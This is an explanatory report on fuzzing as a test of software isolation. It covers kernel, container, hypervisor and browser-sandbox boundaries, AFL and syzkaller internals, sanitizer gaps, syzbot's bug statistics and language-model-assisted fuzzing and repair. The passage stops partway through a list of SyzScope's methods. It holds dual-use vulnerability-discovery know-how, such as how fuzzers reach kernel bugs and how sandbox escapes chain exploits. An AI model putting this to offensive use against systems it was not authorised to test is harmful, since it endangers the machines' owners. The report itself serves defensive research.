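# Kernel, hypervisor and browser-sandbox fuzzing, and how far software isolation can be relied on

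## Isolation boundaries and how fuzzing tests them

Software isolation lets a computer run code that its owner does not trust without exposing the rest of the machine to it. A browser runs programs from every site its user visits, and a cloud provider runs the systems of rival customers on one server. In both cases, privileged software separates the untrusted code from everything else, and the point of separation is called an isolation boundary. Operating-system kernels, hypervisors and browser sandboxes enforce most of these boundaries, and they are large programs that contain mistakes. Fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures, has exposed mistakes in all of them for more than a decade, and AI agents now find more. Most bugs do not let untrusted code cross the boundary, so it is harder to judge from a steady supply of them how reliable the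 boundary is.

### Four boundaries

The kernel enforces its boundary with processes using the processor's privilege levels, of which there are at least two. A process, or running program, runs at the lower level, where it can calculate and use its own memory, but the hardware blocks any instruction that would control a device or remap memory. The kernel runs at the higher level, without these restrictions, and divides memory, disk, network and processor time among the processes. To request a service such as opening a file, a process has to make a system call. It puts the service's number and some arguments in agreed places and executes a special instruction, which makes the processor switch to the higher level and jump to an entry point that the kernel set in advance. The kernel checks the request, carries it out and returns. The input that crosses the boundary therefore consists of system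 calls, their arguments and any data the arguments point to.

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. They have their own file tree and process list, and often their own network addresses. The kernel maintains that view. A container has no kernel of its own, so its processes make system calls to the same kernel as everything else on the host. The input to fuzz is therefore still system calls, and a kernel flaw that gives a process full control may well let it take over the host too.

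A virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel. The hypervisor runs guests and separates them from each other and from the host. Most guest instructions run directly on the processor. When a guest does something that the hypervisor must handle, the processor suspends the guest and passes control to the hypervisor, which is called a VM exit. The hypervisor's input includes hypercalls (deliberate requests from the guest), instructions it has to emulate, and traffic to virtual devices (software that stands in for hardware such as a disk or network card). *Hypervisor Testing Research Papers*, a bibliography of the field, calls virtual devices the primary attack surface of hypervisors. An attack surface is all the code that untrusted input can reach.

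Browsers build on the first boundary and add another. A web page's code runs in a child process that has given up most of its rights, while a parent process keeps the right to open files and performs a limited set of services for the child. The parent and the operating system's kernel enforce the boundary together. An attacker who takes over the child through malicious page content (scripts, images or fonts) can then send crafted messages to the parent or make system calls to the kernel.

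Each boundary also has a trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. It is usually bigger than the attack surface. For example, a Linux device driver runs with the kernel's full privilege, so it belongs to the trusted computing base of every container on the machine, even if no container can reach it.

### System-call filters

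Designers can reduce the part of the kernel that untrusted code reaches, even if they can't shrink the kernel itself. Every Linux process can make a large number of system calls, and seccomp lets it give up the many it will never need. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, dates a much simpler first version to 2005 and the present filters to 2012, and lists Chrome, Firefox, Docker, OpenSSH and systemd among seccomp's users.

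Before running untrusted code, a program gives the kernel a small filter program. The kernel then runs the filter on the number and arguments of every system call. Depending on the result, the kernel executes the call, returns an error instead, passes the call to a supervising process, or kills the caller. Child processes inherit the filter, and where several filters apply, the kernel follows the strictest result. A filter cannot follow a pointer into the process's memory, so an attacker cannot get past it by changing the data there between the check and the use. This also means that a filter can forbid opening files altogether but cannot allow or forbid it by file name.

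The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox," and describes it as a tool for people who build sandboxes. A flaw in a permitted call is as reachable as it would be without the filter, and the whole kernel stays in the trusted computing base.

### The fuzzing loop

Fuzzing began after a thunderstorm caused noise on a telephone line, which crashed the Unix programs a researcher was using from home. That researcher and two colleagues then fed random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of Unix, and crashed or hung roughly a quarter to a third of those they tried on each version (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*). The modern form dates from 2013, when Michał Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). According to *Registered Report* (2022), later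 research converged on AFL.

AFL and its successor AFL++ work in a loop, which Kitsios, Böhme and Bacchelli (2025), in *On Interaction Effects in Greybox Fuzzing*, describe in detail:

1. Generate. The fuzzer picks a seed from a collection of inputs, usually a handful that people wrote to begin with, and changes it.
2. Run. It executes the target program on the result.
3. Observe. It records whether the program crashed and which parts of the code ran.
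4. Keep. It saves a crashing input for a person to inspect, adds an input that reached new code to the collection, and throws the others away.
5. Mutate. It picks again from the enlarged collection and makes further changes. AFL++ has 32 kinds of change, such as flipping a bit, deleting a block or copying in a piece of another seed, and in its main stage applies between 2 and 16 of them at a time.

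A campaign repeats these steps millions of times. AFL differs from Miller's random-character testing in the fourth step, coverage guidance, which keeps and mutates inputs that reach code that no earlier input reached. AFL adds a few instructions at each branch of the program to count every jump from one piece of code to another in a small table. It keeps an input if it causes a jump that no earlier input caused, or if a known jump occurs a markedly different number of times.

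AFL's guidance reaches far more code than blind mutation. The AFL++ project's *Technical Details* reports a test on a program that applies patches to text files. Starting from the same dummy file, blind mutation reached 228 blocks of code and AFL's guidance reached 1,765. Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) describes running AFL on an image decoder, starting with a file that held only the word "hello". The decoder rejected the file, but when AFL changed the first byte to the value that JPEG files start with, the decoder took a slightly different path. AFL kept that variant and built on it, and after about six hours on an eight-core machine it had produced a valid, blank image.

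Zalewski also pointed out that this approach fails when a program compares its input with a long fixed password in one step. A nearly correct guess takes the same path as a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer gets no feedback to build on. For similar reasons, AFL could not handle even moderately complex web pages. Kernels and hypervisors pose the same problem because a call often makes sense only after several others. Fuzzers for them, such as syzkaller for Linux, start from descriptions of valid input.

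### What the oracle can see

To find a fault, a fuzzer must reach the faulty code and also have a way to detect that the run went wrong. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) defines a bug oracle as a program that determines whether an execution violates a given security policy. Miller and his colleagues checked only whether a utility crashed or hung, and ignored what it printed.

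That oracle is too weak for kernels and browsers, which are mostly written in C and C++. A program in these languages can read past the end of a buffer, or use memory it has already freed, and keep running. Sanitizers are run-time checks, usually inserted by the compiler, that report such errors. *RootSink* (Sijwali, Lakshmanan and colleagues, 2026) lists the common ones: AddressSanitizer for accesses out of bounds or to freed memory, MemorySanitizer for uninitialized values, UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for integer overflows, and KASAN, the Linux kernel's version of AddressSanitizer.

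*A Comparative Study of Fuzzers and Static Analysis Tools* (2025) notes that sanitizers rarely raise false alarms but do miss flaws. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found two such cases while assembling a set of known flaws for *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*. In Firefox, two threads could access the same text at once, but AddressSanitizer reported nothing when a test ran the relevant code, because it does not check for races. In the font library FreeType, a debugger showed an index outside its proper zone, but the program had reserved more memory than it needed, so the bad access landed on memory that AddressSanitizer considered valid.

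Some flaws involve no memory error. In March 2025 the security company Kaspersky (2025) caught attackers using one such flaw to break out of Chrome's sandbox on Windows. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025), attributes it to an "incorrect handle" in Mojo, Chrome's system for messages between processes. A handle is a token that gives its holder access to a resource. Kaspersky's Boris Larin remarked that the exploit performed no obviously malicious operation. A fuzzer that watched only for crashes and memory errors could probably have triggered this flaw and recorded a normal run. Richer oracles can check that a stated rule always holds, or compare two systems that should behave alike, but somebody has to write the rule or supply the second system.

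The same limitation applies to testing repairs. In *Rethinking Kernel Program Repair*, Shehada, Feng and colleagues (2025) had language models write patches for Linux kernel bugs, then reviewed 31 of the patches by hand. They judged 14 of them wrong, though each prevented the crash. The absence of a crash after a patch is therefore weak evidence that the bug is fixed. It is weaker still in the kernel, where about a third of the bugs in their set did not trigger reliably even before the patch.

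### From crash to escape

Counts of fuzzing results combine findings of very different severity, so it helps to sort them into five levels. A crash is a failed run that an oracle has flagged. A bug is the mistake in the code that caused it. A vulnerability is a bug that lets an attacker do something the boundary should prevent. A working exploit is an input or program that uses a vulnerability to gain control, typically by running code of the attacker's choice. An escape is a crossing from inside a container, virtual machine or sandbox to the system outside. Where the boundary is between an ordinary process and the kernel, the equivalent of an escape is local privilege escalation, in which a user or process with few rights gains full control of the machine.

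Many fuzzing results never get beyond a crash. When Sijwali and colleagues tried to reproduce 195 Linux crashes using only the original reporter's logs, 142 did not recur. Developers had committed a fix for each, so the bugs were presumably real, but someone with only the report would have known only that a crash had occurred. Crashes also outnumber the bugs that cause them. The 1,954 crashes that the team did reproduce, nearly all in ordinary programs, came from 1,746 distinct bugs.

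Most of the bugs Miller found were not vulnerabilities. A user who crashes his own editor by typing rubbish into it gains nothing he did not already have. But one of the bugs came from the same programming practice as a hole that the Internet worm of 1988 had used, where the input came from strangers over a network. Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on who can supply the input and what they could already do. *The Linux Kernel threat model*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, applies a similar test. It classifies a bug that breaks one of the kernel's protection rules as a security breach, and one that does so only after another breach as a mere weakness. According to the kernel documentation on security bugs, most reports to the kernel's security team turn out to be ordinary bugs.

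Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability depends on the boundary in question. After the Chrome attack, Firefox developers searched their own code and found a similar pattern, listed in the US National Vulnerability Database as *CVE-2025-2857*. An attacker who controlled a child process could get the parent process to return an overly powerful handle. The attacker would first have to compromise the child, but the flaw is still a vulnerability because the sandbox is meant to contain a compromised child. The record mentions attacks only on the Chrome flaw, so as far as is publicly known, the Firefox flaw was not exploited.

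The Chrome attack also shows that running code in a browser does not necessarily let an attacker escape its sandbox. Kaspersky concluded that the attack took at least two exploits, one to run code in the browser and a second to leave the sandbox. The first alone would have left the attackers in a process with few rights. Kaspersky's researchers never obtained that exploit, so they could only infer how it worked.

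Fuzzing led to working exploits for one Linux flaw, CVE-2022-0185. In Hack The Box's *CVE-2022-0185*, its finders recall that they had run syzkaller for a few days when KASAN reported a write past the end of a buffer in kernel memory. Will (2022) announced in *Linux kernel*, a post to a security mailing list, that by the time of disclosure the team had working exploits that gave full control of an Ubuntu system, and others that escaped from containers on a hardened Google system.

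### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a boundary reliable may mean that it has no flaws. A single vulnerability disproves that claim. Fuzzing can't prove it, however long it runs, because it tests only a sample of inputs and catches only the flaws its oracle can detect. Miller and his colleagues conceded that a systematic statement about correctness probably needs formal verification, which is mathematical proof about the program.

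Or they may mean that the boundary has no flaw that a given attacker has the resources to find and exploit. The same boundary can then stop a student but not an intelligence service. Larin attributed the Chrome escape to "highly skilled actors with substantial resources", which suggests that it was hard to develop. A free tool produced the first report of CVE-2022-0185 after running for a few days, although turning the flaw into an exploit took further skill. The effort required also changes, since any tool that makes flaws easier for defenders to find does the same for attackers.

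The weakest claim is that defenders fix flaws before anyone uses them. Chrome failed this standard in March 2025, when Kaspersky saw infections in the middle of the month and Google released its patch on the 25th. Firefox seems to have met it, with a fix recorded two days later. It is hard to say whether Linux met it for CVE-2022-0185. The flaw had been in every Linux release since version 5.1 in 2019, and someone else could have found it and kept quiet before its finders disclosed it in January 2022.

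## How syzkaller fuzzes the Linux kernel

Syzkaller, the fuzzer that found CVE-2022-0185, is the standard tool for finding bugs in the Linux kernel. Google develops it and has run it continuously since 2017 in a service called syzbot. In *LLM-Assisted Fuzzing with Syzkaller*, Nogikh and Wang (2026) count more than 14,000 syzkaller findings sent to the kernel's public mailing lists since 2016, most of them through syzbot.

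Earlier kernel fuzzers made system calls with partly random arguments. Trinity, the best known, passed an open file where a call expected one, but it had no coverage guidance. syzkaller uses both coverage guidance and much more detailed descriptions of what each call accepts.

### Describing system calls

Each input that syzkaller tests is a short program made up of system calls with concrete arguments. syzkaller builds these programs from descriptions of the system calls. syzkaller's *Syscall description language* defines the language used for these descriptions, which give every argument a type. An integer can be limited to a constant, a range of values or a set of flags. The type of a length argument identifies the buffer it measures, so syzkaller can correct the length whenever it changes the buffer. A pointer's type includes a direction, which specifies whether the kernel reads the memory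 it points to, writes to it or does both.

Some values have to come from an earlier call. For example, opening a file returns a handle, a small integer that stands for the open file, and reading the file requires that handle. The language treats such a value as a resource, which some calls produce and others use. syzkaller generally places a call that produces a resource before one that uses it, and passes the value along. Resources can also inherit from one another. A socket is a kind of file handle, so syzkaller can pass a socket to any call that takes a file handle, but it won't normally pass an ordinary file to a call that needs a socket.

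Many Linux system calls combine unrelated operations. For example, `ioctl`, the call for controlling devices, takes a command number, and every driver defines its own commands and the data they take. Syzkaller's descriptions therefore list each command as a separate variant. According to SyzGPT, a fuzzing project built on syzkaller, Linux has over 360 system calls, and syzkaller defines more than 4,400 specialized variants of them. It had just over 1,200 variants in 2016, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference.

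People write most of these descriptions by hand, from documentation or the kernel's source code. The descriptions should list only official values, according to syzkaller's guide, *Syscall descriptions*, even though unexpected values often trigger bugs. A fuzzer can easily generate strange integers by itself, but without a description it struggles to find a valid sequence of calls.

When a single system call can't express the necessary setup, developers write a pseudo-system-call, a small routine that syzkaller treats like any other call. One such routine injects a network packet as if it had arrived from outside. Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) note in *SyzHarness* that writing these routines takes close knowledge of both syzkaller and the kernel subsystem, so most existing ones are general-purpose.

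### A worked example

Take an invented driver for a device called "gadget". A program opens the device, issues a 32-bit command that creates an item and returns a handle to it, and then reads from that handle. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, has a similar interface, in which a command to the KVM device creates a virtual machine and returns a handle to it. A simplified description of the gadget would be:

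```
resource fd_gadget[fd]
resource fd_item[fd]
open$gadget(file ptr[in, string["/dev/gadget"]], flags flags[open_flags]) fd_gadget
ioctl$GADGET_NEW(fd fd_gadget, cmd const[0x4d01]) fd_item
read$item(fd fd_item, buf buffer[out], count len[buf])
```

Suppose a fuzzer without this description already has the right calls in the right order, with the correct file name and valid memory addresses, and fills in the rest with uniformly random 32-bit numbers. It must guess three values exactly: the device handle, the command and the item handle. Each guess has a 1 in 2³² chance of being right (about 1 in 4.3 billion), so the chance of getting all three right is 1 in 2⁹⁶, or about 1 in 8 × 10²⁸. For comparison, one instance on syzbot's dashboard ran 1.08 million programs in about four and a half hours, or roughly 4,000 a minute.

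Coverage guidance alone would greatly shorten the search. A program with the correct device handle reaches the driver's code even when the command is wrong, so the fuzzer keeps that program and can try different commands next. Finding the values one at a time would take about 3 × 2³² tries.

The description eliminates most of the remaining tries. syzkaller copies both handles from the calls that returned them and takes the command from the description, so all three values are nearly always right, though it occasionally passes an invalid handle on purpose. It still has to choose the calls. If it picked uniformly from 4,400 variants, it would choose the read about once in 4,400 tries. Once it has chosen the read, it can add the two calls that the read depends on.

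| Search | Expected tries | Time at 4,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Random arguments, correct calls supplied | 8 × 10²⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| The same with coverage guidance | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 6 years |
| Typed description, calls chosen at random | 4,400 | about a minute |

A fuzzer can do better than guessing uniformly. Linux hands out small numbers as file handles, so a fuzzer that favors small integers soon finds the right ones. The command is harder, and finding it by chance at this speed would take about two years. But the kernel can record the values it compares, so if the driver compares a wrong command with the correct one, syzkaller can read the correct one from the record and try it. This solves the problem of the fixed password that AFL could not get past, as long as the program reaches the comparison. Syzkaller can therefore make some progress on an interface without a description,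 but a command whose data contains nested structures and further handles has many more values to get right.

### Running, measuring and keeping programs

syzkaller generates some programs from scratch and makes others by mutating saved ones. A mutation inserts a call, removes one or changes arguments. To choose which call to insert, syzkaller consults a table that scores pairs of calls by how well they go together, so a program that works with network sockets tends to acquire more socket calls.

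A process called the manager does this work on a machine with a stable kernel. It sends the programs to virtual machines running the kernel under test, where a small executor makes the system calls. A successful test may well crash the kernel and everything running on it, so syzkaller keeps its saved programs and crash logs outside the virtual machines. The manager can then restart the crashed machine and continue testing.

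Syzkaller measures coverage with a kernel feature called KCOV. The compiler adds instructions that record which code a task executes, precisely enough to separate one system call from the next. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *KCOV*, the aim is stable coverage that depends on the input, rather than as much coverage as possible. KCOV therefore ignores interrupts by default and leaves out parts of the kernel such as the scheduler and locking, where the path through the code depends on timing. If KCOV included them, syzkaller would fill its collection with programs that reached new code only by chance. Leaving them out, however, means that coverage can't guide syzkaller towards bugs in those parts. The kernel does some of the work for a system call later, in background threads, and KCOV can record that work only if a developer has marked the code.

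When a call reaches new code, syzkaller reruns the program to check that the result recurs. It then minimizes the program by removing calls and simplifying arguments, and undoes any change that loses the new coverage. It adds the minimized program to its corpus, a collection stored on disk so that the next run can start from it. The syzbot instance in the example had 18,365 programs in its corpus.

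Error-handling code needs special treatment because errors rarely occur in tests. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *syzbot Plumbers 2019* (2019) describes systematic fault injection. The fuzzer runs a call and forces the first operation that could fail to fail, then runs the call again with the second one failing, and continues until it has covered every such operation.

### Kernel sanitizers

KASAN, the sanitizer that detected CVE-2022-0185, has a generic mode that keeps one "shadow" byte for every 8 bytes of kernel memory, recording how many of the 8 the kernel may access. The compiler inserts a check of the shadow before each memory access. KASAN also puts forbidden zones around objects and delays the reuse of freed memory, so that a late access still hits memory marked as freed. The shadow takes up an eighth of kernel memory and the checks slow the kernel down, so this mode is for debugging.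 A version that relies on hardware in newer Arm processors has low enough overhead for everyday use.

KASAN misses an access that jumps over the forbidden zone and lands in another live object. It also misses an overflow from one field of an object into the next, and a late access to freed memory that has already been reallocated. The Linux kernel documentation's *The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)* describes further gaps. Developers exclude some files and functions from the checks, and unless they enable an extra option, some regions of memory share a single shadow page that permits every access.

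KMSAN tracks uninitialized values, which come from memory that nothing has written to, and reports when the kernel bases a decision on one or copies one to an ordinary process. Such a copy is a security flaw because it can reveal whatever the memory held before. KMSAN does not report stale data that was once properly initialized. If developers exempt a function, KMSAN treats everything the function returns as initialized, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Kernel Memory Sanitizer (KMSAN)*.

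KCSAN detects data races, in which two threads access the same memory at the same time without coordination and at least one of them writes. It samples memory accesses, briefly pauses the thread at each sampled access and checks whether another thread accesses the same location. It misses a race if the two accesses never come close enough together during the test. It also misses bugs in which every access is properly locked but the steps are in the wrong order, for example when a thread checks a condition, releases the lock and then acts on the outdated result. Many of the races it does report are harmless. Vyukov (2026) announced in *syzkaller AI agentic framework and MCP server* that syzbot now has an AI agent that assesses them.

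A kernel can run only one of these three sanitizers at a time. A program that triggers a race on a KASAN machine may therefore produce no report, and syzkaller has to trigger the race again on a machine with KCSAN. None of the three detects a missing permission check that causes no memory error.

### What syzbot adds

syzbot keeps building the latest versions of the main kernel branches, runs syzkaller on them and processes the crashes. It first groups them by a short description taken from the kernel's error message, usually the kind of error and the function where it appeared. This is quick but imprecise. syzkaller's *syzbot* explains that while a bug is open, similar-looking crashes join the existing report. syzbot closes the report only after the fix has reached every kernel it builds, and a similar crash after that opens a new one. Until then, a different bug that happens to look the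 same can stay hidden behind the first.

syzbot next tries to extract a reproducer. The crash log lists the programs that ran beforehand, and syzkaller reruns them on fresh virtual machines to find the one responsible, then minimizes it. By default it uses four machines, and according to syzkaller's *Start the syz-manager* the process takes from a few minutes to an hour. If possible, syzbot converts the result into an ordinary C program. Sometimes it fails because the crash depended on a rare race, on state that many earlier programs had built up, or on a coincidence such as a random number that matched an existing object. Bugs with reproducers go straight to the kernel mailing lists, while the others wait in a queue for a person to check.

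With a reproducer, syzbot can also search for the commit (recorded code change) that introduced the bug. It tests older releases until it finds one that doesn't crash, then repeatedly halves the range between that release and the crashing version. It tests each version ten times and marks it as bad if even one run crashes, whatever the crash looks like, because the same bug can appear in more than 50 different ways.

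Unreliable reproducers are a serious problem for this search. If a reproducer triggers its bug in only a tenth of runs, ten runs will all miss the bug 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and one wrong result sends the search in the wrong direction. A search that tests seven bad versions will then classify all seven correctly only about one time in twenty. The search can also go wrong if an unrelated bug crashes an older kernel, or if the bug is older than the sanitizer needed to detect it. In 2019 the success rate was about 50%.

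Developers can test a patch by emailing it to syzbot, which builds the patched kernel, runs the reproducer and usually replies within an hour. A pass may mean little, because the reproducer might not have crashed that kernel version even without the patch. syzbot has also started to write patches itself. A person must approve and sign each one before it goes to the public mailing lists, and maintainers had merged nine by early August 2026 (Nogikh, 2026, *Automating Kernel Bug Fixes*).

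Since August 2025, a pilot version of syzbot has also tested changes before maintainers accept them. According to *syzbot ci* (Nogikh, 2025), the motive is that syzbot takes a median of 51 days to discover a bug after it enters the kernel. The pilot takes proposed patches from mailing lists and fuzzes the changed code for three hours. If a program crashes the patched kernel, the pilot runs it three times on the unpatched one and reports a finding only if that kernel never crashes. It had produced 105 findings by early December 2025. For about 13% of proposals, it could not work out which kernel version the patch belonged to.

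### Timing and hardware

Code coverage is a poor guide to bugs that depend on thread timing, because two threads can run the same code in a harmless order or in one that triggers a bug, and the coverage is the same. The number of possible orders also grows very quickly with the number of steps, and two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. syzkaller runs some neighboring calls at the same time, which finds many data races, but it leaves the exact order to chance.

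Concurrency bugs are hard to reproduce. *SoK* (Bai, She and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,946 fixed syzbot bugs and found that 44.7% of the concurrency bugs had no reproducer, compared with 22.4% of the others.

Specialized fuzzers control the order in which threads run themselves, delaying one thread until another reaches a chosen point. This is slow, and most inputs do not contain a race that justifies the time. Snowboard, an earlier system, ran programs separately and predicted which pairs would interact. Only about 36% of the resulting tests exercised the predicted interaction, because running the programs together changed what they did.

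Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Coupling*, split the work in two. Their fuzzer, DCIGSE, first runs pairs of call sequences together without controlling the order, looking for two threads that access the same memory within a short time limit, with at least one of them writing. A separate process then tries to force the accesses to overlap in only those cases. DCIGSE shortens the time limit to admit fewer candidates when they arrive faster than this process can handle them, and lengthens it when there are too few. A language model helps to mutate the call sequences.

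DCIGSE found 187 data races in eight modules of Linux 6.17, significantly more than two earlier concurrency fuzzers found with the same testing budget. Zhang and colleagues judged 59 harmful and reported them, and developers had confirmed 39 by the time the paper was submitted. Because eight modules are a small part of the kernel, the result is better evidence of how many races ordinary fuzzing misses than of how many remain in total.

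Hardware also limits what syzkaller can test. Bai and colleagues point out that device drivers make up most of the kernel's code and depend on physical devices, interrupts and firmware. Many do nothing in a virtual machine that lacks their device. Syzkaller gets around this for USB by imitating the device in software. It had found about 250 bugs that way by 2019. Other kinds of hardware need their own software imitation or a real machine.

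Even drivers that run in a virtual machine may have no descriptions. Hao (2024) found that syzkaller had none for 10 of 30 drivers that start in the emulator QEMU. Hao's tool, SyzDescribe, derives descriptions automatically from the kernel's code. On the kernel of a Pixel 6 phone, it recovered 154 system-call handlers belonging to 139 drivers, and fuzzing with these descriptions produced 18 crashes.

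### Help from language models

*KernelGPT* (2024) uses a language model to read the kernel's source code and write missing system call descriptions. This saves labor in the step that has always limited syzkaller most, but the fuzzer may still exercise a described call poorly. SyzGPT works on calls that syzkaller describes but rarely covers. It extracts each call's dependencies and uses a model to write starter programs for it, about 88% of which were valid in tests. On average, it covered 18% more code than seven other kernel fuzzers and 58% more of the rarely covered calls. It also found 26 previously unknown bugs, 11 of which developers had confirmed.

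Machine learning can also guide mutation. Syzkaller relies on hand-written rules and chance to choose which of a program's arguments to change. Snowplow, one of the systems in the survey by Bai and colleagues, instead trains a model to predict which arguments are worth changing to reach a given piece of code.

Li and colleagues divide the work differently in SyzHarness, which tries to trigger a known bug given only the patch that fixes it. A language model works out the setup and writes it as a pseudo-system-call, leaving only the uncertain values open. syzkaller then searches those values, trying thousands of inputs a minute. In one case, the patch rejected any length below six. The model alone correctly identified the length as the problem but tried five, and only zero caused the crash. The combination reproduced 78 of 100 flaws from kernelCTF, Google's reward program for kernel exploits,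 in 2.9 hours on average, and 40 of 50 recent syzbot bugs. This is useful for checking fixes, but an attacker could presumably get the same crash from a published patch before users install it.

Developers are also making it easier to fuzz code that is hard to reach through system calls. *Syzbot BoF (2025)*, by Nogikh, Potapenko and colleagues, presents KFuzzTest, which lets a fuzzer pass data directly to an internal kernel function, such as a parser, without the setup that system calls would require. A crash found this way matters for isolation only if untrusted code can get the same data to that function.

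Nogikh and Wang achieved the largest measured gain on syzbot itself by giving syzkaller starter programs that a language model wrote for poorly covered parts of the kernel. Coverage of the USB subsystem rose from 12% to 19%, or by more than 12,000 basic blocks (stretches of code without a branch). Across the kernel, the new programs led to more than 150 reproducible bugs, including out-of-bounds accesses and uses of freed memory. The USB figures imply that the subsystem has roughly 170,000 blocks, so nearly 140,000 had still never run under syzbot. In a test on 500 randomly chosen locations that syzkaller had never reached, the method reached about 16%.

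## What syzbot's record shows about the Linux kernel

syzbot puts the bugs it finds on a public dashboard. Each entry contains the crash reports, a reproducer if syzbot managed to extract one and, once developers have repaired the bug, the commit that did so. With these entries, researchers can count the bugs, time the repairs and test how many of the bugs would help an attacker.

### Counting the bugs

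Published totals differ because they count different things. Bai and colleagues write that syzbot has reported "tens of thousands of bugs", which is more than any exact count supports. The figures below come from the archive of the *syzkaller-bugs* mailing list, Nogikh and Wang, Shehada and colleagues, and *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), a study of how kernel patches evolve.

| What is counted | Total | Date |
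|---|---|---|
| Email threads on the syzkaller-bugs list | 17,281 | May 2026 |
| syzkaller findings sent to kernel mailing lists since 2016 | more than 14,000 | 2026 |
| Bugs that syzbot lists as fixed | more than 7,000 | April 2026 |
| Bugs that syzbot lists as open | more than 1,500 | November 2025 |

Email threads outnumber bugs. Of the 30 most recent threads on the day of the count, six were about proposed patches and two were about the same hang in a USB driver. Another 14 had a number at the end of the title, which syzbot adds when it has already closed a report with that title. One of them, about a network device that the kernel could not remove, had reached number 9.

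Many findings never lead to a fix. The fixed and open bugs total about 8,500, leaving roughly 5,500 findings unaccounted for. Developers presumably marked some as duplicates or invalid, and syzbot closes others automatically when the crashes stop. It had just done so in five of the 30 threads. One of the five was a write to freed memory, which is among the most dangerous kinds of bug. Syzbot closed it because the reproducers no longer worked. Somebody may have fixed the bug by accident, or an unrelated change may only have hidden it.

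Nobody knows how many distinct bugs there are, and the 8,500 entries are the nearest available figure. syzbot groups crashes by title, so one entry can cover two bugs. One bug can also have several reports, and *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can write exploits, had to choose between such duplicates. Crash counts don't help, because a single bug can cause thousands of crashes. syzbot's *Monthly bpf report (Feb 2026)* covers BPF, the part of the kernel that checks and runs small programs supplied by users. It lists 25 open bugs and 318 fixed ones, and one of the open bugs had caused 16,793 crashes.

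### From crash to fix

Bai and colleagues used the dashboard and the kernel's code and email archives to link 6,946 fixed bugs to their crashes, patches and review discussions. The median time from the first crash until syzbot marked the bug as fixed was 35 days, and the mean was 138. For 13% of the bugs it was more than a year, and the longest was seven and a half years.

The early years raise these figures because syzbot first uncovered a backlog of old bugs. The median was 471 days for 2017 and 291 for 2018, but has stayed between 15 and 25 days each year since 2019. The most recent years look faster still only because many slow repairs of recent bugs are unfinished and therefore missing from the data. Bai and colleagues conclude that better tools for finding bugs have not sped up repairs. But those tools also gave developers more bugs to fix, and the repairs they completed got no slower.

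For 3,371 bugs with a full set of timestamps, the team divided each wait into stages and averaged the shares:

| Stage | Average share of the wait |
|---|---|
| First crash to first proposed patch | 51% |
| Revising the patch | 4% |
| Other review, up to the merge | 11% |
| Merge until syzbot marks the bug as fixed | 35% |

Most of the delay before a fix is merged therefore comes before anyone has proposed a patch. The typical bug gets a human reply after 6 days and a patch after 7, but some wait for months. The bug may be hard to understand or its maintainer may be busy, but the timestamps can't show which.

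In the last stage, maintainers have already merged the fix into the main version of Linux, and syzbot is only confirming that the fix has reached the kernels it tests. The 35-day median includes this stage, so it overstates how long the main version stays vulnerable after the first crash. But it leaves out the time before that crash, and so understates the danger. Nogikh's figure for syzbot is that a new bug stays in the kernel undiscovered for a median of 51 days.

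Most people also run modified or older kernels, which receive fixes later. *SyzScope* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case, CVE-2019-2215, a bug in which the kernel used memory it had already freed. syzbot reported the bug, and developers fixed it in Linux within 52 days. The fix took more than a year to reach Android kernels because nobody had recognized that the bug could give an attacker full control of most Android phones. Google realized how serious it was only after attackers had started using it.

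The wait also depends on the kind of bug. Hangs took a median of 111 days and data races took 15, presumably because a race report shows the two conflicting accesses, while the cause of a hang may be anywhere. The wait varies even more between parts of the kernel. The median was 212 days for BPF, where a fix must preserve the safety guarantees of the code that checks users' programs, and 6 days for io_uring, a fast interface for reading and writing data.

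For 26.7% of the fixed bugs, syzbot never found a reproducer, so developers had to work from the crash report alone and could not rerun the crash to test their patch. At least 4.1% of the fixes in the sample repair an earlier fix in the same sample. The true share is probably higher, because the count includes only pairs in which syzbot found both bugs. In one case, a developer stopped the kernel from freeing a network object too early by making it hold on to the object for longer, but the new code failed on sockets that had no such object.

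Language models may eventually shorten the wait for a first patch. Bai and colleagues tried 13 model-based methods on 80 difficult bugs, each of which had taken human developers more than one attempt to fix. The best method repaired five. Specifying where to make the change helped little, and a method given the names of the right files repaired none. However, the models could not compile their patches or run the reproducer, which a developer would normally do.

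All these results come from fixed bugs. The team's data also includes 364 open reports, far fewer than the 1,500 or more that Shehada and colleagues counted. Open reports are most common among the kinds of bug that are hardest to understand. Including the unfixed bugs would make the waits longer and would probably raise the share without a reproducer. The results also leave out bugs that people find by hand, which often arrive with a patch and so skip the longest part of the wait.

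### How many of the bugs are dangerous

A syzbot report describes the first error that a sanitizer or the kernel detected. About 1,600 of the 6,946 bugs, or 23%, involved use of freed memory or out-of-bounds accesses, the errors behind most real exploits. But the reported error type can understate a bug's severity, because syzkaller stops the run at the first error, and a worse one might have followed if the kernel had continued.

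Zou and colleagues built SyzScope to find out what would have happened next. They called a bug high-risk if it could make the kernel write to memory it should not write to, free memory wrongly, or jump to an address taken from corrupted memory. Anything else was low-risk, including reads of the wrong memory and plain warnings. They then took 1,170 bugs that looked low-risk and had reproducers, and searched for worse consequences in three steps:

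1. Fuzzing. For up to three hours, syzkaller mutated the reproducer while the kernel kept running after errors. The team did this only for fixed bugs, where the patch allowed them to check that a new crash came from the same bug.
2. Static analysis. A program read the kernel's code for up to an hour, looking for dangerous operations that the corrupted data might reach.
3. Symbolic execution. For up to four hours, another program treated the corrupted memory as unknown values that an attacker might choose, and worked out whether any choice would lead the kernel to a dangerous operation.

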